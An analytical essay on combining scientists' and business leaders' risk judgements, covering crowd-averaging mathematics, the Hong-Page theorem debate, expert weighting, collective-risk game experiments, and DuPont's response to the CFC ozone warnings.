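*Development and analyses of stakeholder driven conceptual models* compared conceptual models of Caribbean fisheries made by seven groups, including academics and local businesses. The groups differed considerably on which parts of the ecosystem were important, though they shared a concern for habitats and water quality. The comparison shows that such groups have different views to pool, but not whose views were more accurate.

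Outside fisheries, the evidence is mixed. In the NOMIS Foundation's *Diversity discovers better problems, not just better solutions* (2021), the philosopher Ophelia Deroy writes that researchers have struggled to show that more diverse groups reliably find better solutions. She argues that diversity matters more when people decide which problems to study and which outcomes count. On that view, scientists and business leaders would contribute most when an assessor is drawing up the list of risks.

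### When an average beats the better group

In 1906, 787 people at a country fair guessed the weight of an ox. Nobody guessed it exactly, but Jones and colleagues report that the average was within 0.8 percent of the true weight. Some short algebra shows why averaging works well and what it does not guarantee.

Let *t* be the true value, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> the estimate of person *i*, and *m* the average of all the estimates. Each person's error has two parts:

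*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *t* = (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *m*) + (*m* − *t*).

Squaring both sides gives

(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *t*)² = (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *m*)² + 2(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *m*)(*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *t*)².

Now average this over everyone. The middle term vanishes, because the estimates above the average exceed it by exactly as much in total as the others fall short of it. Moving the first term on the right to the other side leaves

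(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *t*)² − average of (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *m*)².

The squared error of the average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. The economist Scott Page named this the diversity prediction theorem. Unless all the estimates are the same, the average therefore has a smaller squared error than the individual estimates have on average, though the best individual estimate may still be more accurate.

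If scientists put the chance of a disaster at 30 percent and executives put it at 10 percent, an equal average gives 20 percent. The table shows the errors, in percentage points, if the true chance is 18 percent or 40 percent.

| | True chance 18% | True chance 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' error | +12 | −10 |
| Executives' error | −8 | −30 |
| Average squared error | 104 | 500 |
| Spread | 100 | 100 |
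| Squared error of the average | 4 | 400 |
| Error of the average | +2 | −20 |

Suppose scientists put a risk at 30 percent and executives put it at 10 percent, for an average of 20 percent. If the true chance is 18 percent, it lies between the two estimates, and the average is closer to it than either one. If the true chance is 40 percent, both estimates are too low, and averaging in the executives' estimate doubles the scientists' error from 10 points to 20. The groups disagree by the same amount in both cases, so an assessor cannot tell from the size of a disagreement whether averaging will help.

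The general condition for two groups follows from their errors. Call the smaller error *a* and the larger *b*, ignoring their signs.

- If both errors lie on the same side of the truth, the average is wrong by (*a* + *b*)/2. This is never less than *a*, so the average cannot beat the better group.
- If they lie on opposite sides, the average is wrong by (*b* − *a*)/2. This is less than *a* only if *b* is less than 3*a*.

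An equally weighted average of two groups' estimates is more accurate than the better group's estimate only if the true value lies between the two estimates and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. If scientists estimate a 30 percent chance and the other group estimates 10 percent, the average is more accurate only when the true chance is between 15 and 25 percent. If the true chance is 27 percent, the scientists are wrong by 3 points and the average by 7.

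A larger spread reduces the error of the average only if the average individual error stays the same, and the identity doesn't guarantee that. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* uses this point to explain why some advocates of diversity are wrong to read the identity as a reason to seek out people who disagree as much as possible. If the executives in the example had said 0 percent instead of 10, the spread would have risen from 100 to 225. But with a true chance of 18 percent, the average squared error would also have risen, from 104 to 234, and the pooled estimate would have been wrong by 3 points instead of 2.

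### Shared errors and discussion

More estimates help little if they share the same error. Suppose that every estimator is right on average, with a typical error of σ, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The expected squared error of the average of *n* estimates is then

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*.

Only the second part shrinks as *n* grows. If individual estimates are typically wrong by 10 points, the average of a hundred unrelated estimates is typically wrong by 1 point. If the correlation is 0.5, that average is typically wrong by about 7 points, and adding more estimates from the same population would not reduce the error below that. A second group is useful to the extent that its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Scientists and the Forum's panel made the same error in 2019, when both overlooked infectious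 disease.

A less accurate source can improve an average if its errors are different enough. The experiments in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* combined people's intuitive judgements with analytical ones. In two of the three experiments, errors were less correlated between the two ways of thinking than within either. In the third, analytical judgements were individually more accurate, yet mixed crowds were still more accurate than purely analytical ones. A gap in skill is therefore not by itself a reason to leave business leaders out. But the participants differed only in how they approached a question, and none had a business interest in the answer.

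People in the fishery studies drew their maps alone, but scientists and executives who write an assessment together will influence each other, and a confident speaker can lead everyone into the same mistake. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports that people who gain personally from their answers conform more, which makes the group's decisions worse. Discussion can also spread good information. Aminpour Mohammadabadi notes that in experiments, connected groups did better than isolated individuals when no member was much more central than the others, while people in groups that depended on a few central members tended to copy those members.

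*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that teams find better solutions if they keep considering several candidates for longer before they agree, for example because each member talks to only a few others. An assessor could collect written estimates from scientists and executives before letting them debate, to keep a record of what each group believed before it heard the other. Delaying agreement slows consensus, which matters if the group has to act soon.

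### Can diversity beat ability?

In 2004, the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made the bolder claim that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the individually best ones. They offered a theorem and computer simulations. Their theorem is about searching for a solution, so it doesn't follow from the averaging identity.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that meets the theorem's assumptions. Three solvers try to reach *d*, one of four possible solutions, *a* to *d*. Each solver takes a starting point and moves to a better solution if it can.

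| Starting point | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.25 | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* | 0.50 | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | 0.75 | *d* | *c* | *c* |
| *d* | 1.00 | *d* | *d* | *d* |

If all four starting points are equally likely, solver 1 does best alone, with an average result of 0.75, against 0.69 for each of the others. A team of copies of solver 1 does no better than solver 1, because from *a* every copy gets stuck at *b*. Solvers 1 and 2 together always succeed. From *a*, solver 1 moves to *b*, solver 2 then moves to *c*, and solver 1 moves to *d*.

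The theorem extends this to large groups. It assumes that there are unlimited copies of each type of solver and that one type performs best. If the pool is large enough, a team of its best performers consists entirely of copies of that type. A large enough random team, however, contains every type, so someone in it can always find the next improvement.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson pointed out that the theorem needs a further assumption, that no two solutions have the same value, and argued that with this assumption it amounts to a very simple claim. She also argued that the diverse teams in the simulations succeeded because they were chosen randomly, not because they were diverse. Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 and the philosopher Daniel Singer in 2019. Singer argued that diversity did explain the teams' success, and he attributed the dispute partly to unclear ideas of what makes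 a group diverse.

Romaniega considers these replies insufficient because they focus on the simulations and keep the theorem's assumptions. His main objection is that the theorem compares a varied team with a team of clones. When he replaced the clones with what he regards as more realistic assumptions, he proved the opposite, that ability beats diversity. He also argues that the varied team wins because it contains someone able to make progress where the others are stuck. His own example supports this, since solvers 1 and 3 differ but a team of the two still gets stuck at *b*.

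For scientists and business leaders, two other assumptions matter at least as much. The theorem requires everyone to rank the solutions in the same order. An executive who ranks them by cost and a biologist who ranks them by the number of species saved could keep undoing each other's changes. The theorem also requires that no solver makes a solution worse, which is plausible if people can test each proposal. But they can't test in the same way whether 20 percent is a better estimate of the probability of a rare disaster than 10 percent. The theorem therefore supports bringing in an engineer from industry who knows how to get past a particular obstacle, but not averaging the industry's estimate of risk with everyone else's.

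### Weighting people by tested accuracy

If one group is more accurate, equal weights give its judgements too little influence. The German pike study tested unequal weights but found no reliable basis for setting them. It gave fisheries managers a weight of 0.6, club managers 0.3 and anglers 0.1, reversing the order of the groups' sizes. This order happened to match how much each group said it knew about fish ecology. The score rose only from 0.56 to 0.59, less than the gain from using the median.

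The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that bases each expert's weight on a test. Before estimating the unknown quantity, experts answer questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5 percent chance that the truth lies below the low value, a 50 percent chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 5 percent chance that it lies above the high one.

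The analyst then scores each expert on statistical accuracy and on how narrow their ranges are. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below the expert's low value about once, above the high value about once, and between them about 18 times, half on each side of the middle value. An expert whose ranges miss the truth eight times is overconfident and scores badly on accuracy. Narrow ranges score better because a very wide range can contain the truth without being useful. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

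Evidence for the method is fairly good, though much of it comes from Cooke and his collaborators. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 professional studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 on a measure that combines statistical accuracy with the narrowness of the ranges. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights were slightly better on statistical accuracy alone. In a larger analysis of 530 experts in 2021, Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi found differences in performance too large to be luck, which suggests that a test can identify better judges.

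Better weights cannot fully correct an average if everyone is wrong in the same direction. In the earlier example, the scientists put the chance at 30 percent and the executives at 10 percent. Giving the scientists three times the executives' weight raises the pooled estimate from 20 to 25 percent. If the true chance is 40 percent, this reduces the error from 20 points to 15, but the scientists alone are wrong by only 10, and no weighted average of the two estimates can exceed 30 percent. If the true chance is 18 percent, the new weights increase the error from 2 points to 7.

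Rare events are a further problem because nobody can observe their true chance. Suppose one group thinks a disaster has a 1 percent chance each year and another thinks the chance is 3 percent. Ten years without a disaster are 90 percent likely if the first group is right and 74 percent likely if the second is. After ten such years, an assessor who first found the two estimates equally plausible should be only 55 percent confident in the lower one.

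Cooke's method tests experts on other questions instead of waiting for the disaster, so its weights are useful only to the extent that those questions relate to the disaster. Climate scientists might do better on questions about past rainfall, and executives on questions about repair costs or how long a factory stays closed after a flood. An assessor who tested everyone only on rainfall would then give the executives little weight, even on the parts of the loss they know best.

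## Games in which a group must prevent a shared loss

An accurate estimate of a danger helps prevent it only if enough people act, and each person may prefer to leave that to the others. Researchers study this choice with games played for real money. They set the risk and tell the players what it is, so they can change one thing at a time and see whether groups still act together.

### The collective-risk game

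*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game on which many later experiments build. Six students each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then sees what the others gave. If the account reaches a threshold of €120 by the end, the players keep whatever money they have left. If it doesn't, they lose that money with a probability they all know from the start. An equal share of the threshold is €20 each, half of a player's money.

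Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk. The table's two middle columns show a player's expected earnings if nobody contributes and if everyone gives €20.

| Chance of loss below €120 | Nobody contributes | Everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Groups tried harder when the risk was higher. This supports the first premise of the obstruction argument, that a party's actions depend on how likely it thinks a loss is. If the true risk were 90 percent but everyone believed it was 10 percent, the group would presumably act like the groups in the bottom row and lose nearly everything.

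At the 10 percent risk in the bottom row, players do better on average by keeping their money, so those groups were right not to pay, and their result is not a failure of collective action. The top row is more troubling because it suggests that shared urgency is not enough. All sixty players in that row knew that the risk was 90 percent and that €120 would remove it, and paying would have left each of them five times better off on average than doing nothing. Half the groups still fell short, most of them narrowly.

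### An uncertain loss and an uncertain threshold

Outside the laboratory, groups rarely know how large a shared loss would be or how much effort would prevent it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment that separated these two kinds of uncertainty, with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. The experiment used four versions of a game, each played by ten groups of ten.

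Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, from a budget of €11. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. These payments stood for the benefit of slowing gradual climate change, although the students heard nothing about the climate. If the group contributed too few chips, every player also lost a larger sum, which stood for a catastrophe. A separate €20 that players could not spend ensured that nobody left in debt.

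In the basic version, the group needed 150 chips to avoid a loss of €15 each. In the second, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and in the fourth, both were uncertain. All values within a range were equally likely, and after the players had contributed, a spinning wheel on their screens picked one. Before contributing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

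| | Both known | Loss uncertain | Threshold uncertain | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average total that players proposed | 152 | 149 | 166 | 167 |
| Average pledge per player | 14.7 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| Average total contributed | 150.9 | 155.5 | 77.2 | 79.9 |
| Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Groups certain to suffer it | 2 | 0 | 9 | 7 |

When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe, even though half of the 20 did not know how large the loss would be. When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of 20 groups contributed so little that catastrophe was inevitable. The other four reduced its probability to between 80 and 93 percent, but all four suffered catastrophe when the wheel was spun.

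The incentives explain this contrast. Suppose that the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players have given 15 each. Giving 15 would cost the tenth player €6. Giving nothing would save that €6 but lose the player €0.75 in payments from the missing chips, plus the €15 loss from missing the threshold. Giving would be the better choice even if that loss were only €10, the smallest possible, so uncertainty about its size doesn't affect the decision in this case.

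When the threshold is uncertain, there is no longer a point at which one player's failure to give causes the whole loss. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Adding the ordinary payment of €0.05 brings this to €0.20. An expensive chip costs €1, so no player gains by buying one alone. But the chip is worth €2 to the group of ten, so everyone would be better off if all the players bought all their chips.

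Players were also far more likely to keep their pledges when the threshold was known. In that case, 98 percent contributed at least as much as they had pledged, and the only two groups that failed did so because one player in each gave far less than promised. With an uncertain threshold, 82 percent of players broke their pledges if the loss was known and 75 percent did so if it was not. Someone who pledges 15 chips towards a known target of 150 has good reason to keep the promise as long as the others believe it and do their part. With an uncertain threshold, that reason disappears, and players told the researchers that they had made proposals partly to encourage others to give.

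Differences in risk perception did not cause these groups to fail. Everyone had the same information, and players' average guesses about the threshold and the loss were close to the true averages. Players who disliked taking risks contributed no more than the rest. Agreeing about the danger, and even understanding it correctly, was not enough when nobody knew how much the group had to contribute to prevent it.

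Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate negotiations. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, countries recognised the scientific view that warming should stay below 2 degrees Celsius, then pledged cuts too small to achieve it. If governments doubt that disaster begins at 2 degrees, each has little reason to pay for the cuts needed to avoid the last tenth of a degree. This could explain why the pledges fell short even if scientists and everyone else agreed about the risk, but a laboratory game that students played once for a few euros cannot establish that it does.

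The result is also a problem for the robustness argument. An assessor who adds executives' estimates of a threshold to those of scientists may end up with a wider range. If the threshold is that uncertain, the wider range is more accurate, but it also weakens each party's reason to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg think much of the uncertainty will remain despite further research. They recommend agreements that give countries a separate reason to take part, such as trade restrictions on those that stay out.

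### Thresholds with unknown odds

Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but parties to a real dispute may not know even the odds. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues tested the effect of unknown odds in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (2014), with 180 students in groups of six. As in the 2008 game, each player had €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. A group that missed the threshold was certain to lose 90 percent of its remaining money. Players could propose a total for the group twice during the game.

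Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. Ten others knew only that it was one of thirteen amounts from €0 to €240, all equally likely. The last ten groups knew the thirteen amounts but not the odds of each. For these groups, the experimenters sent a student to another room to distribute 52 balls among the amounts in any way he or she liked, without knowing the purpose. They later drew one of the balls to set the threshold.

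| | Threshold known | Odds known | Odds unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total contributed | €121 | €101 | €83 |
| Lowest and highest total | €120–126 | €58–122 | €26–118 |
| Groups that gave at least €120 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Groups that gave at least €100 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The drop from €121 to €101 was not, on average, a failure to cooperate. Contributing leaves players with less money to lose, so it is hardly worth giving enough to meet a high threshold. With known odds, the best total for the group is €100, which gives it only a 46 percent chance of avoiding the loss. The damage came from variation between groups, some of which gave little more than half the best amount. Purely selfish players would have given still less, at most €40 in total.

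Unknown odds may be worse than known ones, but this is less certain. The average fell by a further €18 when the odds were unknown, but the remaining difference was not statistically significant after Dannenberg and colleagues accounted for players' first proposals and first-round contributions. With ten groups in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Players' first-round contributions predicted their group's later contributions much better than their proposals did. With unknown odds, the correlation was 0.78 for first-round contributions and 0.24 for proposals, and the correlation for proposals could easily be due to chance. The group that ended with €26 had started with €6, while the group that ended with €118 had started with €14. Some of the correlation between first-round and later contributions may exist only because generous people give generously in every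 round. The players' own accounts suggest that early contributions also influenced others. Among players who faced unknown odds, 40 percent said that they had invested less than planned because their co-players invested little, compared with 3 percent of players who knew the threshold.

Of these conditions, unknown odds come closest to the situation of a government that gets conflicting forecasts from scientists and an industry. The government doesn't know which forecast to trust, so it cannot settle on one set of probabilities. The comparison is loose, however, because the students heard no forecasts and had no reason to suspect anyone of bias.

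The success of the ten groups that knew the threshold also helps explain why groups failed in 2008. In both experiments the threshold was €120, and a group that missed it could expect to lose 90 percent of its remaining money. Only half the groups succeeded in 2008, when players could not make proposals, whereas all ten succeeded when they could. The experiments differed in other ways, including that the loss in 2008 was only probable, but the chance to agree on a target is a plausible reason for the improvement. If so, the groups that failed in 2008 needed a way to coordinate rather than more alarm about the risk.

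### Players who face different risks

In all of these games, everyone in a group faced the same risk. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (Merhej, Melo and colleagues, 2022) used a computer simulation to study groups whose members faced different risks. Its 200 simulated players met in random groups of six. Each player started a game with the same wealth and contributed either 10 percent of it or nothing. If at least three of the six contributed, nobody suffered a loss. Otherwise, each player risked losing 70 percent of its remaining wealth. For half of the 200 players, the probability of this loss was above the average, and for the other half it was below the average by the same amount.

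The agents learned from past results instead of calculating what to do. Each agent kept one running score for contributing and another for not contributing. After every game, it added the result to the score for the action it had just taken, and older results gradually counted for less. The higher an action's score, the more often the agent chose it. Economists had earlier found that this learning rule describes how people behave in similar games.

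Although the agents did not work out their pay-offs, doing so shows when a difference in risk should matter. Take an agent with a wealth of 1 that values money linearly, so that losing twice as much is exactly twice as bad. Suppose that it is decisive, because exactly two of the other five contribute. If it contributes, it keeps 0.9 for certain. If it doesn't, it keeps 1 when the loss fails to occur and 0.3 when it does. With a risk of *r*, that comes to 1 − 0.7*r* on average. Contributing is better if

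0.9 > 1 − 0.7*r*, which means *r* > 1/7.

A decisive player should therefore contribute when it believes the risk is above about 14 percent. Scientists and executives who disagree would act differently only if their estimates were on opposite sides of that figure.

Players seldom know that they are decisive. Let *q* be the probability that exactly two of the other five contribute, and *f* the probability that fewer than two do, in which case the group fails whatever this player does. Not contributing then leaves an average of 1 − 0.7*r*(*q* + *f*). Contributing leaves 0.9(1 − 0.7*rf*). The second amount is larger if

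*r* > 1/(7*q* + 0.7*f*).

When the player is certain to be decisive, *q* is 1 and *f* is 0, which gives 1/7 again. The table shows the results when each of the other five players contributes independently with the same probability.

| Chance that each other player contributes | Chance of being decisive | Risk above which contributing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 51% |
| 40% | 35% | 38% |
| 60% | 23% | 60% |
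| 80% | 5% | Never |

The required risk is high at both ends of the table. When the others rarely contribute, one more contribution is probably wasted. When they nearly always contribute, the group will probably succeed anyway, so a selfish player can keep their money. A player's belief about what the others will do can matter more than their belief about the danger. If each of the others has a 40 percent chance of contributing, for example, executives who raised their estimate of the risk from 20 to 30 percent would still not pay. They would pay even at 20 percent if they learned that exactly two others had committed to contributing.

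The simulation results follow the same logic. When the average risk was at least 30 percent, raising the risk by 10 percentage points for half the agents and lowering it by 10 for the other half made little or no difference to how often groups succeeded. Both types still had good reason to contribute. When the average was 10 percent, the same change left half the agents with no risk and the other half with a 20 percent risk. The two types then behaved very differently, and fewer groups reached the threshold.

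Merhej and colleagues next held the average risk at 50 percent and widened the difference in risk between low-risk and high-risk agents. As the difference grew, groups succeeded less often. Low-risk agents reduced their contributions by more than high-risk agents raised theirs, so the total fell. The steepest drop came when half the agents faced no risk and the other half were certain to suffer the loss if their group failed.

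Part of this imbalance comes from the rules of the game. A high-risk agent cannot give more than 10 percent of its wealth, however great the risk. Even if every high-risk agent always contributed and no low-risk agent ever did, about one in three random groups would fail because they had fewer than three high-risk agents. Outside the game, a coastal city or an insurer with a great deal to lose can pay more than an equal share, which would make up for some of the others' indifference. However, the agents gave more than was in their own interest, according to the calculation above. At every level of risk that Merhej and colleagues tested, a single agent could have gained by contributing less if the others had not changed their behavior.

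Experiments on wildlife management gave similar results. Carpenter and Kreitmair, in *Wealth and risk heterogeneity effects*, found that groups whose members faced different levels of risk cooperated less than groups whose members faced the same risk, except when those at high risk also had less money. In that case, the mixed groups cooperated about as much as the uniform ones. Unequal risk therefore need not prevent collective action, and its effect depends partly on how wealth is distributed.

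A low-risk party may decline to contribute because the outcome matters little to it, rather than because it hopes others will pay. Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2022) drew this distinction in *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Risk Diversity and Financial Incentives*, then added payments to their simulation so that agents facing different risks could give each other a reason to cooperate. With suitable payments, mixed populations cooperated more than populations in which everyone faced the same risk. For example, a firm on high ground may fully accept a flood forecast and still see no reason to pay for a dam. Firms in the valley might persuade it to contribute by offering payment, but more evidence about the floods won't.

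### Different beliefs about the same loss

Scientists and business leaders might face the same loss but disagree about its probability. Merhej and colleagues apply their results to this case as well, arguing that agents behave the same way whether they differ in their actual chance of suffering the loss if the group fails or only in what they believe that chance to be. They conclude that societies need to align people's perceptions of risk.

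Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2022) modelled risk perception directly in *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity in Individual Risk*. Their agents learn through training games, in which each agent's perceived risk determines how often it suffers a loss when the group fails. If the true risk is 50 percent, an agent that perceives it as 30 percent suffers a loss in 30 percent of failed games, while one that perceives it as 70 percent suffers a loss in 70 percent of them. After training, the researchers calculated how both would fare at the true risk. They found that such differences in perception can reduce cooperation and increase losses.

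Underestimating a danger does not protect people from it. If floods strike a town in half of all years, they strike the sceptics' houses as often as anyone else's, and after a few years the sceptics have reason to revise their estimate. Neither group could learn much from a disaster that happens once a century. Executives who doubt a forecast usually base that view on reports, colleagues or their own interests, and the simulation includes none of these. It therefore represents parties with different exposure to the danger much better than parties with different beliefs about it.

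In the model, the true risk is also exactly midway between the two groups' estimates, so half the agents overestimate it and half underestimate it by the same amount. Bringing the groups into agreement therefore gives everyone the correct estimate. In a real dispute, the groups might instead settle on the lower estimate. The simulated populations contributed less when the average risk was lower, so such an agreement would reduce collective action.

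In 2022, Merhej and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work on differences in risk perception in the collective-risk game. None of the experiments described here gave players conflicting beliefs about the same loss. A direct test would show half of each group one forecast and half another, then let the players talk. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with shared resources, such as a pool of money that everyone can draw from. Dannenberg and colleagues report that in some of these, the less people knew about the size of the resource, the more they overestimated it and the more they took. Mistaken beliefs can therefore cause collective action to fail, although in those experiments group members shared the same mistake.

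Barrett and Dannenberg's game can be used to estimate roughly which disagreements would do most harm. Suppose half the players in each group are worried and half are relaxed, and they disagree only about the probability of the €15 loss. A player whose 15 chips would complete the required 150 should contribute them if he or she puts that probability above 35 percent. If the worried players put it at 90 percent and the relaxed ones at 50, all of them would still have reason to contribute.

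Now suppose that they agree about the loss but not about the threshold. The worried players correctly believe it is 150 chips, while the relaxed players are sure that 120 is enough. If everyone gives an equal share of the total they think necessary, the worried five give 15 each and the relaxed five give 12, for a total of 135, and everyone suffers the loss. The worried players could make up the difference by giving 18 each. But if they pledge this in advance, the relaxed players will conclude that they need to give only 6 each to reach 120. The worried players would then need to give 24 each to reach 150, but nobody can give more than 20.

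A group could therefore fail to prevent a shared loss because its members disagree about how much effort is enough, even if each of them feels certain. The two global surveys provide no evidence of this, because neither included a question about how much action would prevent each risk.

Better information about a risk doesn't always increase cooperation either. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026), the probability of loss changes from game to game, and every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Some agents always contribute and some never do. A third type gives up a little of its payoff to find out the risk, and contributes only if the risk reaches a set level, which Zhou and colleagues call the agent's tolerance. Agents tend to copy others who have done better.

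Adding the third type increased cooperation and the share of groups that reached their target when its tolerance for risk was low, but reduced both when its tolerance was high. An informed agent with a tolerance of 20 percent contributes in 80 percent of games, while one with a tolerance of 70 percent contributes in 30 percent. If business leaders act only on very high risks, a more accurate risk assessment could make them refuse more often. However, all the informed agents in the model learn the same correct figure and share the same tolerance, so the model represents a demanding standard for action rather than a disagreement about the size of the risk.

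Groups can sometimes succeed without persuading the members who refuse to contribute. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports an experiment in which players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. These messages improved outcomes, even in culturally mixed groups. They did not change the behaviour of committed free riders, but they helped cooperative players keep contributing after their group had fallen behind. The paper suggests that climate negotiators may achieve more by building on existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics. However, free riders are not necessarily sceptics. Evidence of a danger might persuade someone who doubts it, but is unlikely to persuade someone who already accepts the danger and still refuses to contribute.

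## Two industries warned by scientists: CFC producers and Exxon

In a laboratory game, the experimenter tells the players how large the risk is, but companies have to judge it themselves, often from evidence that threatens their own products. In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and many spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. From 1977, scientists at the oil company Exxon warned its managers that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, eventually supported a global treaty against CFCs. ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, was still publicly questioning climate science in the 2010s.

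### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that harms people, crops and marine life. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air and found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, then worked out what would become of them. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and break apart, which releases chlorine (Cl). The chlorine turns ozone (O<sub>3</sub>) into ordinary oxygen (O<sub>2</sub>):

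Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>.

The chlorine atom emerges from the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy a large number of ozone molecules.

DuPont owned more than half of the American capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont responded to scientists' warnings by joining other chemical companies in paying for several years of academic research, and that it asked politicians to wait two or three years for the results. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs added $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. The promise committed DuPont to very little at first, because the company would judge when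 the evidence was good enough.

Consumers moved faster. In 1975 the household goods company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The US government then phased out most sprays containing CFCs, but European governments did not, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market.

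The scientific case against CFCs then weakened for a few years. Around 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16 percent of the ozone layer, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed restricting their other uses. In 1982 and 1983 the Academy lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont stopped funding its research into substitutes. That was a reasonable response to a smaller risk, but DuPont also had a commercial reason, because customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

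In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. No model had predicted this, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible. Environmental groups called for immediate cuts in CFCs anyway, and the head of the EPA argued that experimenting with the atmosphere had become too risky.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to reassess the danger from CFCs, using models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report. They knew from the chemical industry's reporting system that CFC production was growing again, by several percent a year, as demand for refrigeration and foam replaced the lost demand for aerosol sprays. In nearly every scenario they tested, this growth led to significant ozone loss. Their work is a small example of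 the robustness argument, because the conclusion depended on both the kind of model atmospheric scientists used and the industry's production figures.

In September 1986, DuPont changed its position and announced its support for an international agreement to limit CFC emissions. It still saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels, but all the models now predicted significant ozone depletion if emissions grew to between three and five times those levels. Emissions triple in about 37 years at a growth rate of 3 percent a year, and in about 23 years at 5 percent. Because scientists could not specify a safe growth rate, the company thought it prudent to limit emissions worldwide.

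Governments signed that agreement, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Shortly afterwards, scientists published measurements from research aircraft showing chlorine monoxide over Antarctica. Since chlorine produces this compound as it destroys ozone, the finding was strong evidence that chlorine caused the hole. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Less than a week after the report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

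### A treaty before a shared view of the risk

When governments signed the protocol, the main parties still disagreed about how dangerous CFCs were. EPA officials had argued that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from building up. DuPont thought the science justified a limit but no immediate reduction, and European producers would accept only a limit that left some room for growth.

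Part of this disagreement was about how far ahead to look. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so freezing emissions would have slowed the build-up without stopping it. The build-up stops only when emissions fall to the rate at which natural processes remove the chemicals. If nature removes 15 tonnes for every 100 emitted, emissions must fall by 85 percent. The treaty's 50 percent cut matched neither the EPA's assessment nor DuPont's.

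The treaty thus came before a shared view of the risk. In 1987 the EPA and DuPont agreed only that unlimited growth would eventually do harm. This is evidence that parties can act together without shared urgency, although some of them felt a great deal of it. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the image of a hole in the sky alarmed the public and created political pressure while scientists were still arguing about the hole's cause. DuPont did not need to share that alarm, because it could see that governments were likely to act on it.

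By March 1988, DuPont's own scientists had concluded that only a near-total end to CFC production would restore the ozone layer. Two years later, governments took the stronger step of agreeing to a complete phase-out. A shared view of the risk may therefore influence how far parties go more than whether they act at all.

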